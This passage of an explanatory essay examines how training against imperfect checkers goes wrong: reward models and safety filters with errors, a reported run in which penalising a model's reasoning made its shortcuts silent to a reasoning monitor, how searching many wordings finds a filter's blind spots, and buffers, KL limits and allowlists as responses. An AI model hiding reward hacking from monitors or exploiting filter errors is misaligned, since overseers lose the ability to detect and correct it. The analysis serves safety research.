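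However, an imperfect checker does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Such a model still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of any number of answers does no harm. (The same error in a filter with a fixed threshold would cause wrong verdicts, all close to the threshold.) The damage depends on whether the checker overrates some bad answers that the system can learn to produce.

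In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training made misbehaviour harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

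If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start, 11 silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled while open ones fell by about a tenth. A monitor that looks for incriminating words would presumably give the silent ones low scores, so more checks just below its threshold would not find them.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning.

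### Closer checks or a buffer?

Developers can respond to a binding limit by measuring more accurately or by keeping the system some distance from it. Suppose the time-saving vehicle's speedometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. If the vehicle aims for the limit of 50 km/h, it exceeds it half the time. To reduce that to 1%, it has to aim for 47.7 km/h, which adds 35 seconds to the 12-minute trip. With a speedometer five times as accurate, it can aim for 49.5 km/h and lose only 7 seconds.

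The loss from a narrow buffer is roughly its width times the shadow price of the limit, here 2.3 × 0.24 minutes. The loss is therefore zero where the limit doesn't bind and large where the system would gain much from a slightly looser limit. Better measurement is worthwhile when it causes a smaller loss than the buffer it replaces.

With AI filters, a buffer stops the system from fully answering some legitimate requests. Anthropic's temporary block on almost all biology requests was a very wide buffer. Boundary Guidance is also a buffer, because it keeps answers away from the threshold on both sides. It lowered the three larger models' helpfulness on harmful questions, where a good answer might have offered a safe alternative, by between 0.18 and 0.33 points. The loss was much larger with a weaker filter (ShieldGemma-2B) and a reward based only on distance from the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B's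 overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10, although its harmfulness also fell, from 0.46 to 0.11.

A buffer that is wide enough for random errors may be too narrow for a system that searches for favourable ones. Suppose a filter's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and training in effect tries 100 wordings of a forbidden answer and keeps the one with the lowest score. The most favourable of 100 random errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so an answer that should score 0.7 will score about 0.45 and get past a threshold of 0.5. With 10,000 wordings, the most favourable error averages almost 3.9 standard deviations. The developers would then have to lower the threshold to about 0.3 to block the answer, which would cause more false alarms.

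Gross scoring errors are worse. If one wording in 1,000 gets a score near zero regardless of its content, a search through 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search through 10,000 will almost certainly succeed. More accurate scores near the threshold can't prevent this, and a buffer could do so only by blocking nearly everything. The developers have to find the blind spot and correct it.

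One way to look for blind spots is to label a sample of the system's current outputs, regardless of score, and retrain the checker on those labels. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeated retraining of this kind slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Another option is to limit the amount of optimisation, which keeps the system close to behaviour that the developers have already tested. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far it is worth going. If people have compared M pairs of answers to train the reward model, and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

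√(the smaller of log M and K).

Setting the budget K well below log M leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while setting it well above log M risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many labels justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, although the labels came from a large reward model rather than from people.

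Aouad and colleagues' result also implies that additional labels soon bring very little. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. But the result assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It doesn't cover labels collected during optimisation on the answers the system has by then learned to give, and these may help more.

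A limit on KL divergence can be misleading. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely affecting the divergence. The legal model had lost a third of its correct answers when its divergence was about 0.007, far below any budget calculated from the law for a realistic number of labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, so it also prevented any real improvement that would have come later.

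Arbital recommends a stricter buffer that permits only categories of action people have examined and approved. This avoids the endless list of penalties, since a substitute that nobody has thought of is forbidden by default. It suits an agent that needs only a few kinds of action, such as payments to known suppliers, but a general-purpose chatbot would lose most of its usefulness because nobody can approve every kind of harmless request in advance.

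Developers can also keep some checkers out of training. Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If nothing rewards a model for hiding a shortcut there, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a better chance of finding it. But developers then can't train directly on the monitor's findings, even when the monitor catches a model cheating.
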